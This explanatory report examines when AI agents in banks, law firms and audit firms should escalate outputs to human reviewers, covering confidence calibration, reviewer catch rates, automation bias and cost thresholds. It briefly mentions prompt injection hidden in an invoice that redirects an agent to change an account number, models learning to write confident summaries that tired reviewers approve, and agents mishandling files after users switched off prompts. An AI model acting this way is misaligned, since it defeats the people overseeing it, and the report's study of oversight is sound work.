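An agent whose steps each have an independent 99% chance of being right gets all of them right only about 82% of the time over 20 steps (0.99²⁰), and about 61% of the time over 50. A bank that measured only the accuracy of individual steps would think the agent far more reliable than it is.

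Multiplying the scores for each step is unreliable because real steps are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, so a score of 50% for each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the scores gives a 25% chance of completing the task. But if both steps depend on the same coin toss, the agent completes the task half the time, and if the second step succeeds only when the first fails, the agent never completes it. In an accounts department, one blurred scan could cause an agent to misread both the order number and the amount.

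The bank can avoid this problem by testing its threshold on complete runs. Farzaneh and Simeone do this with a procedure called Learn-Then-Test, which tries a set of thresholds on runs with known results and accepts only those that meet the chosen targets with high probability, at least 90% in their case. The guarantee assumes that future runs resemble the test runs. If no threshold passes, their agent continues without escalating, because escalation in their setting means an expensive call to a larger model. A bank would instead want a clerk to review everything.

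A confidence score for the final answer can also miss an error in an earlier step. Suppose the agent takes an exchange rate from an outdated table and then does all the arithmetic correctly. It may still give the total a high confidence score, because nothing in the calculation looks doubtful. An agent with a memory can also store a guess in one task and retrieve it in the next as if it were a fact.

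Confidence in a fact is different from confidence that an action is permitted. The agent may correctly read new bank details from an invoice and be 99% sure of them, but have no authority to update the supplier's record. A high token probability for the update shows only that the model was likely to choose it. The bank should check permissions with fixed rules outside the model, so that the answer does not depend on a probability.

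### Testing agents' confidence over whole tasks

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can predict their own success as they work. In their first experiment, the open model Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions that required it to look up and combine several facts, with a limit of six steps per question. After each step, it gave a probability that its final answer would be correct.

It answered 66% of the questions correctly. Over all steps, its forecasts had a calibration error of 12.5 points and an AUROC of 0.59, so they ranked successful runs only slightly above unsuccessful ones. The errors were larger at some steps. Forecasts were on average 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high among the few runs that reached a sixth step.

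For comparison, the researchers built a simple formula based only on the number of steps the agent had taken. Its calibration error was 4.6 points and its AUROC was 0.56. The agent's forecasts may have ranked the runs slightly better, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer and stronger model, answered 72% of the same questions correctly, but it was overconfident at every step and its calibration error was 24.8 points. Its forecasts ranked the runs better than the step count did, though the step count was almost useless here because most runs were equally short.

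The longer tasks took place in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household in which an agent might have to find an object, clean it and put it away within 50 steps.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 416 |
| Success rate | 51% | 32% |
| AUROC of the agent's forecast | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of the step count | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Average error of the forecast in the last ten steps | 42 points too high | 83 points too high |

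Counting steps worked well because failing runs tended to continue until the limit. An AUROC of 0.29 means that Llama's forecasts were usually higher in runs that went on to fail, so a supervisor would have done better to ignore them. Recalibrating these forecasts cut the calibration error almost to zero but raised the AUROC to only 0.50, because the correction gave nearly every run the same score, like the model that scores every invoice at 95%.

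The agents were also confident when they made their first error in a run, with both models stating an average confidence of about 85% in the action they were taking. They later recovered the lost progress in about six out of ten such runs, but completed the task in only about one in ten because they had used too many steps.

Household tasks are very different from accounting, and the long experiments used small models. The researchers also did not test repeated sampling or activation probes on these runs. As they did, a bank can still test the scores separately for early and late stages of a task and compare them with a trivial predictor, such as the number of steps or invoice pages. If the trivial predictor ranks errors as well as the agent's own score does, the score adds nothing.

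### Results on financial documents

The test closest to the invoice agent is *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, read fields such as amounts and dates from public collections of real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74. Asking each model five times and measuring how well its answers agreed was no better, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.73, and cost five times as much.

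The researchers then built a score mostly from other evidence. One group of checks covers whether the text is legible and whether ordinary text-recognition software reads the same value. Another compares the value's position on the page with its position in similar documents, so that a "total" in an unusual place gets a lower score. A third checks that the values follow rules, such as that dates are valid and amounts add up. A conventional statistical model combines the results into one probability. This score raised the AUROC to between 0.91 and 0.93 on the real invoices and order forms, and to 0.99 or more on the synthetic invoices. Adding a comparison of the two models' readings improved it slightly more.

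If up to 10% of the fields released without review may be wrong, the combined score could release 49% to 72% of all fields, while the models' own signals could release only 0.1% to 7%. This is strong evidence for checks that don't rely on a model's own confidence signals. But a 10% error rate is far too high for payments, and a single match depends on several fields. If it depends on three, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, all three will be right only 73% of the time.

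In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) reached a similar result on the same collection of real invoices. His score compares two readings of each document and adds signals about image quality and layout. It had an AUROC of 0.928. About 73% of all fields were correct, but in the top confidence band 99.1% were, which is much closer to what a bank could accept. Kumar works for Perfios, a financial software company, so a bank would want to reproduce the result on its own invoices.

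Scores have done less well on questions that require calculation. Wang's questions, written by financial analysts, ask for figures such as a growth rate or a share of a total. Among the answers on which all the samples agreed, his probes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best signal from the models' output had 0.55 to 0.63. People who reviewed the 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that the probe ranked as most doubtful would see 45% of its errors, compared with 37% if the answers were ranked by P(True) and 20% if they were chosen at random.

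Even with that improvement, the bank couldn't use the system, because the model was right only 70% of the time. Of 1,000 answers, about 300 would be wrong, and reviewers would see about 135 of those. The other 165 would be among the 800 released answers, an error rate of about 21%.

*Pinocchio* (2026) illustrates the same limit with newer models in a hypothetical tool for investment analysts. Uncertainty scores would save about a fifth of the reviewing, but people would still have to review 78% or 79% of the answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 to bring accuracy up to 95%.

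### Results on legal questions and accounting work

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) had three consumer products reach conclusions on legal cases and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The rate of high-confidence errors was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. These rates differ enough that a law firm can't assume its own tool will behave like any of the three.

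In one case, Meta AI treated the question of whether a 2018 amendment applied retrospectively as settled, and rated its confidence at 10 out of 10. It had missed that a court had recalled its own earlier ruling on the point. A model that has not seen the later decision has no basis for lowering its rating. A partner cannot work out from the error rates how many mistakes he would find by reading only the answers with low confidence ratings. He would also need the ratings of the correct answers and a risk-coverage curve for his firm's own questions.

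The invoice tests cover the first stage of bookkeeping, reading the document. An agent that posts the invoice also has to choose the right account and month, and decide, for example, whether to record a roof repair as an expense or add it to the value of the building. A field score of 99% for the amount covers none of those choices. Wang's questions are about published accounts, and test whether a model can calculate from figures that accountants have already classified.

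The accounts department could test a score for these choices on past entries if experienced accountants first agreed on the correct treatment of each one. Where they disagree, the measured calibration depends on whose answer the department counts as correct. For an estimate such as the bank's losses on doubtful loans, nobody will know the right figure until the borrowers repay or default, which may be years after the auditors sign their opinion.

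## Measuring what human reviewers catch

A bank that has tested its agent's confidence scores knows roughly how many errors would get through if it relied on them. To judge whether that is too many, it also has to know how many errors the clerk misses today.

Suppose the agent produces 1,000 matches, of which 20 are wrong, and the clerk reviews them all. She catches 60% of the errors, or 12, and misses 8. She also wrongly alters 1% of the 980 correct matches, which adds about 10 errors. About 18 matches are wrong after her review, compared with 20 before it, so a day's work has reduced the total by only about two.

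The outcome depends on how accurate the agent was to begin with. If 50 matches were wrong, the same clerk would leave about 30 errors, which is a real improvement. If only five were wrong, she would catch three and add about ten, leaving 12. Review reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs wrongly altered

This clerk's review leaves the number of wrong matches unchanged when the agent's error rate is about 1.6%. If the error rate falls below that and she keeps working the same way, the bank would have fewer wrong matches without her review.

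A false alarm isn't always as harmful as a missed error, though. If the clerk can only send a match back, a false alarm delays the supplier's payment by a day or two. If she can type in a different payment number, the bank may pay the wrong supplier. The accounts department should therefore count rejections and changes separately.

### Measuring a reviewer's catch rate

The bank can't get the 60% and the 1% from its records, because they count the errors the clerk missed as correct matches. It could plant errors and count how many she finds. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this method for testing people who oversee AI agents.

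Someone outside the department could plant 50 wrong matches over a month and set the payment system to hold those payments even if the clerk approves them. If she catches 30, her estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. With 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%. Planting all 50 on one day would spoil the test because she would face more than three times the usual number of errors and would probably start checking more carefully.

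The planted errors should resemble the agent's own, such as a duplicate invoice or a supplier with almost the right name. AB, the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, argues that firms designed their traditional reviews to catch human mistakes, such as faulty calculations, and that these reviews are failing to catch AI mistakes.

Planting errors tests only for mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, a second reviewer can redo a random sample of matches from the original documents, without seeing the agent's answer or the clerk's decision. Suppose the clerk found 12 errors in the sample, the second reviewer found 15, and nine were the same. The clerk caught nine of the second reviewer's 15, or 60%. If the two miss errors independently, the sample contains about 12 × 15 ÷ 9 = 20 errors, including two that neither found. That assumption is optimistic, since a good forgery would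 deceive both, so the true number of errors is probably higher and the clerk's catch rate lower.

The second reviewer also checks the clerk's changes. In the opening example, the clerk changes 22 matches, but ten of those changes are wrong and she misses eight real errors. A monthly report showing only the total would look reassuring, because 22 is close to the true number of errors. If the bank calibrated the agent's confidence scores against her decisions, it would fit the scores to her mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related risk in training, where a model may learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers accept if developers treat approvals as evidence of success.

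Review software can log how long the clerk spends on each match and what share of matches she changes. The share she changes sets an upper limit on her catch rate, though neither figure measures the rate itself. If the blind sample suggests that 2% of matches are wrong and she changes only 0.3%, she can't be catching more than 15% of the errors.

### Automation bias in experiments with professionals

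Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a deliberately incorrect grade for a student's exercise. Each teacher saw one exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either an 8 or a 2, so the grade was always three points off. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest read that an AI system had.

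When the grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague gave new grades that were still off by 1.4 points on average. With the AI label, the average error was 1.6 points, and a regression estimated that the label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred to the AI most.

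The 1.4 points matter as much as the 22%. These teachers had the answers marked in front of them, and on average they left nearly half of the error in place even when they thought a person had made it. A bank that blamed automation bias for everything its clerk missed would overlook this more general weakness. The difference between harsh and generous grades also suggests that loan officers might let an agent's wrong refusals stand more often than its wrong approvals, but this would need to be tested on loans.

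In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after receiving AI advice. The advice moved an expert's estimate across a 25% cut-off in 67 of 560 cases. It corrected a wrong judgement in 29 of them and turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in the other 38, so the rate of automation bias was about 7% of all cases. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it made them larger.

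Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. When experts did work that matched their real jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), respondents from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds of following a wrong AI recommendation than members of the public.

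The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An accounts department creates the same problem if the clerk can approve a match with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it.

Reviewers also reject good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Some worked alone, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and some from a model that used both. Their pay depended on how the chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned significantly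 more by always following the advice. Yet even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and the discriminatory one shifted their choices against women and Italians. Both were conventional statistical models, so the result may not apply to language models, which can explain their advice fluently. Still, a high rate of disagreement does not prove careful review, because some of these professionals overrode the advice to suit their own preferences. Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes similar resistance among experienced auditors, who may discount AI-supported advice because it seems to make their own expertise obsolete.

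There is hardly any direct evidence of what lawyers catch when they review AI work. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, concludes that existing research barely describes how often AI fails at legal work, how badly, or how easy the failures are to detect. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions doesn't fill that gap, although Datoo notes that it had grown to 1,598 cases by 9 June 2026. Public defenders in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. A law firm that tests its reviewers by planting errors in its own drafts should therefore include real cases cited for something the court never decided.

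### Rare errors and repeated approvals

Every teacher in the Greek experiment saw a wrong grade, but the clerk may read 50 correct matches before she sees a wrong one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for an object missed it about 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, and about 30% when 1% did. If the same happens with invoices, a clerk's catch rate will fall as the agent improves. A bank still using a rate it measured two years ago, with a worse agent, would then be overestimating the current one.

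Supervising an agent step by step is also difficult because the agent keeps interrupting to ask for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt showed a command from which the user could not tell what would happen to the files.

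*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point where agents produce more than people can properly check, and warns that agents may pass this point unnoticed long before anything fails. Warning reviewers about errors seems to help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who were warned reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not.

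According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's data on its own agents suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Users who manually approve fewer actions are therefore not necessarily less attentive. They may be focusing on where they expect trouble, although the data can't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

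Mitchell and colleagues expect reviewers to get worse over time. A clerk who only approves matches gradually forgets how to make them, so she becomes less able to see when one is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that draws on studies of many kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how quickly an accounts clerk would lose her skill. Matching some invoices without the agent every week would slow the loss and show how accurate she is by herself.

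### Whether people and AI do better together

Researchers have run many experiments comparing people and AI working together, as when a clerk reviews an agent's matches, with each working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of over 100 such experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. It reports Hedges' g, the difference between two average results in standard deviations. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

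The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, and reports almost the same result. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so there is far less evidence for the loss than for the gain. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

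In accounting, too, people did better with AI help than without it. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, ran a pilot experiment in which randomly chosen participants had AI help in assigning transactions to accounts. They worked faster and more accurately than the other participants, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). This is evidence for giving an accounts department an agent, but showing that a person should check everything the agent does would require a comparison with the agent working alone.

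The 2026 analysis gives some support for dividing the work. When people and AI handled different parts of a task, their combined results compared more favorably with those of people alone and with those of whichever performed better alone. This finding applies only loosely to sending the clerk just the doubtful matches, which divides the work by item rather than by part of the task. The researchers also stress that these patterns are exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Results varied widely between experiments, and a bank whose clerk is much better than its agent could still gain a great deal from full review.

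### How a displayed confidence score changes review

If the clerk sees the agent's score next to each match, she can use it to decide how carefully to check the match. Without a score, people tend to trust language models too much. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read their answers. Readers overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

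*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) also cites several studies in which conveying uncertainty reduced people's reliance on a model, whereas explanations tended to increase it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who saw the AI's confidence followed its correct suggestions more often and its wrong ones less often. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made no significant difference.

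Choi and Xie also studied records from 79 small and midsize firms whose accounting software shows a confidence score with each suggestion. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that experienced accountants seemed more likely to step in when the score was low. Stanford GSB, Choi's business school, reports that junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions even when the software had flagged them as uncertain. A bank may therefore get little from the scores if it treats checking as routine work and gives low-scoring matches to its newest clerk.

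Reviewers who see the agent's proposed answer may adopt it even when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes 122 questions that went to people because a model had low confidence in its answers, 76 of which were wrong. Seeing the model's two leading answers made people much more accurate on the questions it had got right. It did not meaningfully help on the questions the model had got wrong, where people adopted a wrong answer more often than not. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show this pattern. For low-scoring invoices, the screen could hide the agent's match until the clerk has chosen a payment herself. This would take her longer, but she would have fewer matches to do.

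A high score probably does make reviewers less careful, because reviewers who follow the AI more when it is confident will also accept more of its confident errors. Suppose the clerk catches 12 of 20 errors, or 60%, without scores. With scores, she catches 80% of the errors among low-scoring matches but only 20% among high-scoring ones. If 14 of the 20 errors have low scores, she still catches about 12. If 18 do, she catches about 15, and if only ten do, she catches ten. The percentages are hypothetical, but they illustrate why a score with poor discrimination can make review worse than no score. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports that Meta AI gave its conclusions an average confidence of 9.1 out of 10 in the legal test described earlier, so a lawyer who relaxed whenever the score reached 9 would check very little.

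*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding the AI's answer when it was unsure reduced the harm from automation bias among clinicians, but they missed more conditions. Reviewers may read the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The accounts department can measure how seeing the model's confidence scores affects its clerk's review by showing the scores for a random half of the matches and hiding them for the rest. The planted errors should include some with high scores. If she catches 60% of those high-scoring errors when the score is hidden and 30% when she can see it, the department should hide the scores during review and use them only to decide which matches she reviews.

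### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee an algorithm effectively. He thinks the evidence suggests they can't. He argues that requiring oversight anyway makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for the harm the system does.

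A bank's board could make this mistake with the invoice agent by accepting a 5% error rate because a clerk checks every match, without asking how many errors she catches. If she catches 60% of them, 2% of all matches would still be wrong, plus any correct matches she changes to wrong ones. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. A private bank has no public approval process, but its independent validators could ask for the same evidence.

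The main reply to Green is that review also secures accountability and redress, which catch rates don't measure. This is convincing on redress, because an officer reconsidering a refused loan has an objection and often new facts to examine, which give her a reason to look closely that the clerk lacks on her 700th match of the day. It is less convincing on accountability, because a clerk with ten seconds per match has less control over the result than the manager who set that limit. A firm can reduce routine approvals and keep both safeguards, provided it holds that manager accountable and gives the people who handle complaints the time and power to reverse decisions. It would still have to meet legal requirements for meaningful human involvement in some decisions.

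### Signs of rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs of it that a firm can monitor, though most could also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it may indicate | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same | The clerk has stopped reading | She has learned where to look |
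| Complicated items take no longer than simple ones | She approves everything at the same pace | The screen already sets out the difficult parts |
| She disagrees with the agent less and less | Fatigue or growing deference | The agent has improved |
| She rarely opens the original invoice, even for large payments | She relies on the agent's summary | The screen shows the original |
| She misses planted errors | Her checking has become less effective | The planted errors are harder than real ones |

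The blind second review can often show whether a clerk is changing fewer matches because the agent has improved or because the clerk is missing more errors. For example, a clerk who used to change 2% of matches may now change 0.5%. If the error rate in the blind sample has also fallen to about 0.5%, the agent has probably improved. If it is still 2%, the clerk is missing at least three-quarters of the errors.

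Law firms and auditors can look for similar signs of cursory review. A law firm's document system may show that a partner approved a 40-page brief four minutes after opening it, or never opened the cases it cites. An audit firm's records may show that a manager signed off 60 working papers in the hour before a deadline.

This monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to judge people's performance. The data would then become less informative. A clerk whose bonus depends on time per match can leave each match on the screen without checking it, and one who must show a set number of changes will alter correct matches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. The accounts department could also check how many matches it expects the clerk to review in an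 hour.

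## Deciding which outputs a person must see

Once the bank has tested its agent's confidence scores and measured how many errors its clerk catches, it can decide which outputs she should review. It should first identify the actions that need a person's approval whatever the score, then set a threshold only for the rest.

### Actions that always need approval

Human approval should be mandatory if a law or professional rule requires a person, if nobody could reverse the action, if the amount is large, or if the action is outside the authority the firm has given the agent.

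| Feature | Bank or broker | Law firm | Audit firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule requires a person | Publishing an advertisement to US retail investors | Citing a case in a court filing | Reviewing the significant judgements in an audit |
| Nobody could reverse it | Sending money to a new overseas account | Giving a client's confidential emails to the other side | Publishing the audit opinion |
| The amount is large | Paying £400,000 to a supplier | Advising on an £89 million claim | Accepting a £6 million estimate when £5 million is material |
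| The agent lacks authority | Changing a supplier's bank details | Offering to settle a dispute | Reducing the number of invoices the team tests |

Some of these actions become less dangerous if the firm slows them down. If the bank holds every payment to a new account for a day, the clerk can still stop a wrong one, so the payment may no longer need approval in advance.

The amount of money involved is only a rough guide to the possible damage. FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment* quotes the regulator's warning that an agent doing a minor task may still have access to a lot of sensitive data. An agent that files suppliers' letters makes no payments, but if it can open the whole supplier database, it could email thousands of bank details to the wrong person. The bank should either require approval for bulk data transfers or remove the agent's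 access to the database.

Software outside the agent has to enforce these rules. Shankar S, who responded to the FSB's draft as an individual, objects that a low confidence score, as a trigger for human review, is not independent of the agent. The objection is strongest when someone is attacking the agent. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* notes that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, can redirect the agent's actions. Hidden text in an invoice could lead the agent to change an account number and report 100% confidence. A fixed rule in the payment system would still stop the change. Payment limits should apply to the total paid to each supplier, or a fraudster could avoid a £10,000 limit by sending three invoices for £4,000 each.

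The firm also has to decide what counts as approval. Design Pty Ltd's *Response to Consultation* points out that the FSB's draft calls for human approval without explaining how a firm should record or later verify it. A click on a screen and a cryptographically signed record of one specific payment could both qualify. The company also distinguishes proof of identity from proof that someone meant to approve a particular act. It cites the 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup, in which criminals faked the people an employee saw and heard on a call. Design Pty Ltd is developing a physical device for signing approvals, so it has an interest in the argument, but the distinction is useful without it. A bank can record the payee, account number and amount that the approver saw, and cancel the approval if any of them changes before it sends the payment.

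The list should be short, because a clerk who has to approve hundreds of payments a day will probably stop reading them.

### Setting a threshold for the rest

Suppose a careful review costs £20, or half an hour of an employee's time at £40 an hour. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of online content moderation, calculates the cost of review the same way, multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly rate. Suppose also that a wrong payment costs the bank £2,000 on average. This figure should cover the money the bank fails to recover and the work of correcting the mistake, so it may be much lower than the payment. A mistaken £5,000 payment that the supplier returns the next day costs only some staff time.

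Let p be the chance that a match is correct. If the bank releases the match, its expected loss is (1 − p) × £2,000. If a perfect reviewer checks it, the bank pays £20 and loses nothing else. Review is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × error cost > review cost

which is the same as

p < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost) = 1 − (20 ÷ 2,000) = 99%.

If a review costs £20 and an error costs £2,000, review is worthwhile when the model's confidence is below 99%. At 98%, the expected loss is £40, so the review is worth paying for. At 99.5%, the expected loss is £10, so the review costs more than it saves. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a £2 review and a £200 error would also give a 99% threshold.

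The formula also helps explain why large payments belong under mandatory approval. If an error would cost £400,000, the threshold is 99.995%, or one error in 20,000 matches. The bank would need to check several times that many matches of the same kind to confirm that a score of 99.995% was accurate, and few banks make that many £400,000 payments.

Different mistakes need different thresholds. If the agent wrongly reports that no payment matches an invoice, the supplier waits a few days and complains, which might cost the bank £50. If a review costs £20, a person should check that conclusion only when the agent's confidence is below 1 − (20 ÷ 50), or 60%. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, give a more extreme example, a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assume that missing a warm day costs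 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm three times as much. A prediction that the river is safe should then go to an expert if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a prediction that it is too warm should go only if that chance is above 33%.

### Allowing for an imperfect reviewer

The clerk will miss some errors, so reviewing a match removes only part of the expected loss. If she catches 70% of errors and leaves correct matches alone, review is worthwhile when

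(1 − p) × 70% × £2,000 > £20

which gives a threshold of 1 − (20 ÷ 1,400), or about 98.6%. The formula sends her slightly fewer matches because each review achieves less.

The threshold hardly moves, but her misses are expensive. If the bank releases a match with a 95% chance of being right without review, it expects to lose £100. If she reviews the match first, the bank still expects to lose £30, plus the £20 cost of the review. Raising her catch rate from 70% to 90% would save another £20 on each such match. The bank may therefore gain more by helping her catch more errors than by adjusting the threshold.

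If she also changes 1% of correct matches to wrong ones, and each of those errors costs £2,000, the threshold falls to about 97.2%, because reviewing a match that is probably right can introduce an error.

A quick look of half a minute costs about 33p of her time. If she caught 70% of errors that quickly and never changed a correct match, she should look at every match below about 99.98%. If she wrongly changed 1% of correct matches, the threshold would drop to about 98.6%, so for quick checks false alarms matter far more than wages. If she can only send matches back, so that a false alarm does little harm, it makes sense for her to look at almost every match she has time for.

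Sometimes the person does the task again instead of checking the agent's answer. For this case, Shaikh derives a threshold equal to the person's reliability minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the error cost. If that ratio is 1% and an accountant gets 99% of these entries right, the threshold is 98%. If she gets 95% right, it is 94%. The formula also includes the cost of the agent's remaining work. If the agent would need another £10 of computing to finish a long reconciliation, the threshold rises by half a percentage point, because escalating now avoids that expense. Money spent on earlier steps doesn't affect the threshold.

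The accountant may even be less accurate than the agent. Yu and colleagues show that when a person's decision replaces the model's, review raises accuracy only if the person is right more often than the model on the cases that reach them. In their river tests, the break-even point was about 93%. A bank should compare the accountant with the agent on the escalated entries, because an agent that is 99% accurate overall may be right on only 80% of those. An accountant who gets 90% of them right would then halve the errors.

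### When the agent overstates its accuracy

If the agent's scores were always five percentage points too high in the earlier example with a perfect reviewer and a 99% threshold, a match with a 94% chance of being right would score 99%. The bank would release it and escalate only matches with a lower chance. For a match at 94%, the bank would accept an expected loss of £120 (6% of £2,000) to save a £20 review.

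Understated confidence also wastes money, by causing unnecessary review. If the scores are five points too low, even a match that is certain to be right scores 95%, and a person has to review everything. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias, whether the scores are too high or too low.

The bank may not be able to fix overstated scores by raising the threshold. Scores can't exceed 100%, so every match whose real chance of being correct is between 95% and 100% gets a score of 100%. The bank would have to release all of these matches or none of them, even though some carry an expected loss of £100 and others almost nothing.

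### How language models choose when to escalate

A bank could skip the formula and tell the agent to ask for help whenever it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models that made this choice themselves, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral). The four main tasks were to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, served as an extra check. All five tasks came from large collections of recorded human decisions.

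In each test, the model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. Before the prediction, the researchers usually told it how reliable a simple rule was for cases of that kind, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They compared cases with different levels of accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

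The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. A value above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were all correct. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano had a higher threshold (91%) than the larger GPT-5-mini (53%), but the larger Qwen3.5 model had a higher threshold (81%) than the smaller one (56%). If an accounts department let its agent decide when to ask for help, switching to another model from the same supplier could greatly change the clerk's workload, even if the instructions stayed the same.

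To measure the models' implicit estimates of their own accuracy, the researchers removed the statement about reliability and worked out which stated accuracy would have produced the same rate of escalation. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%), the model behaved as if it was more accurate than it was. On average, GPT-5-mini behaved as if it was 80% accurate, close to its actual 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments. These estimates come from the models' behaviour, so they may differ from the percentages the models would give if asked.

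To try to correct this behaviour, the researchers told two models that a wrong action would cost four times as much as escalating. At that ratio, a model should act only if its chance of being right is above 75%. The researchers counted how often each model chose the option with the lower expected cost.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
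| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning worked much better together than either did alone, but even GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples, did better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the stated accuracy, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. It then chose correctly almost 100% of the time, including on the film task, which was not in its training.

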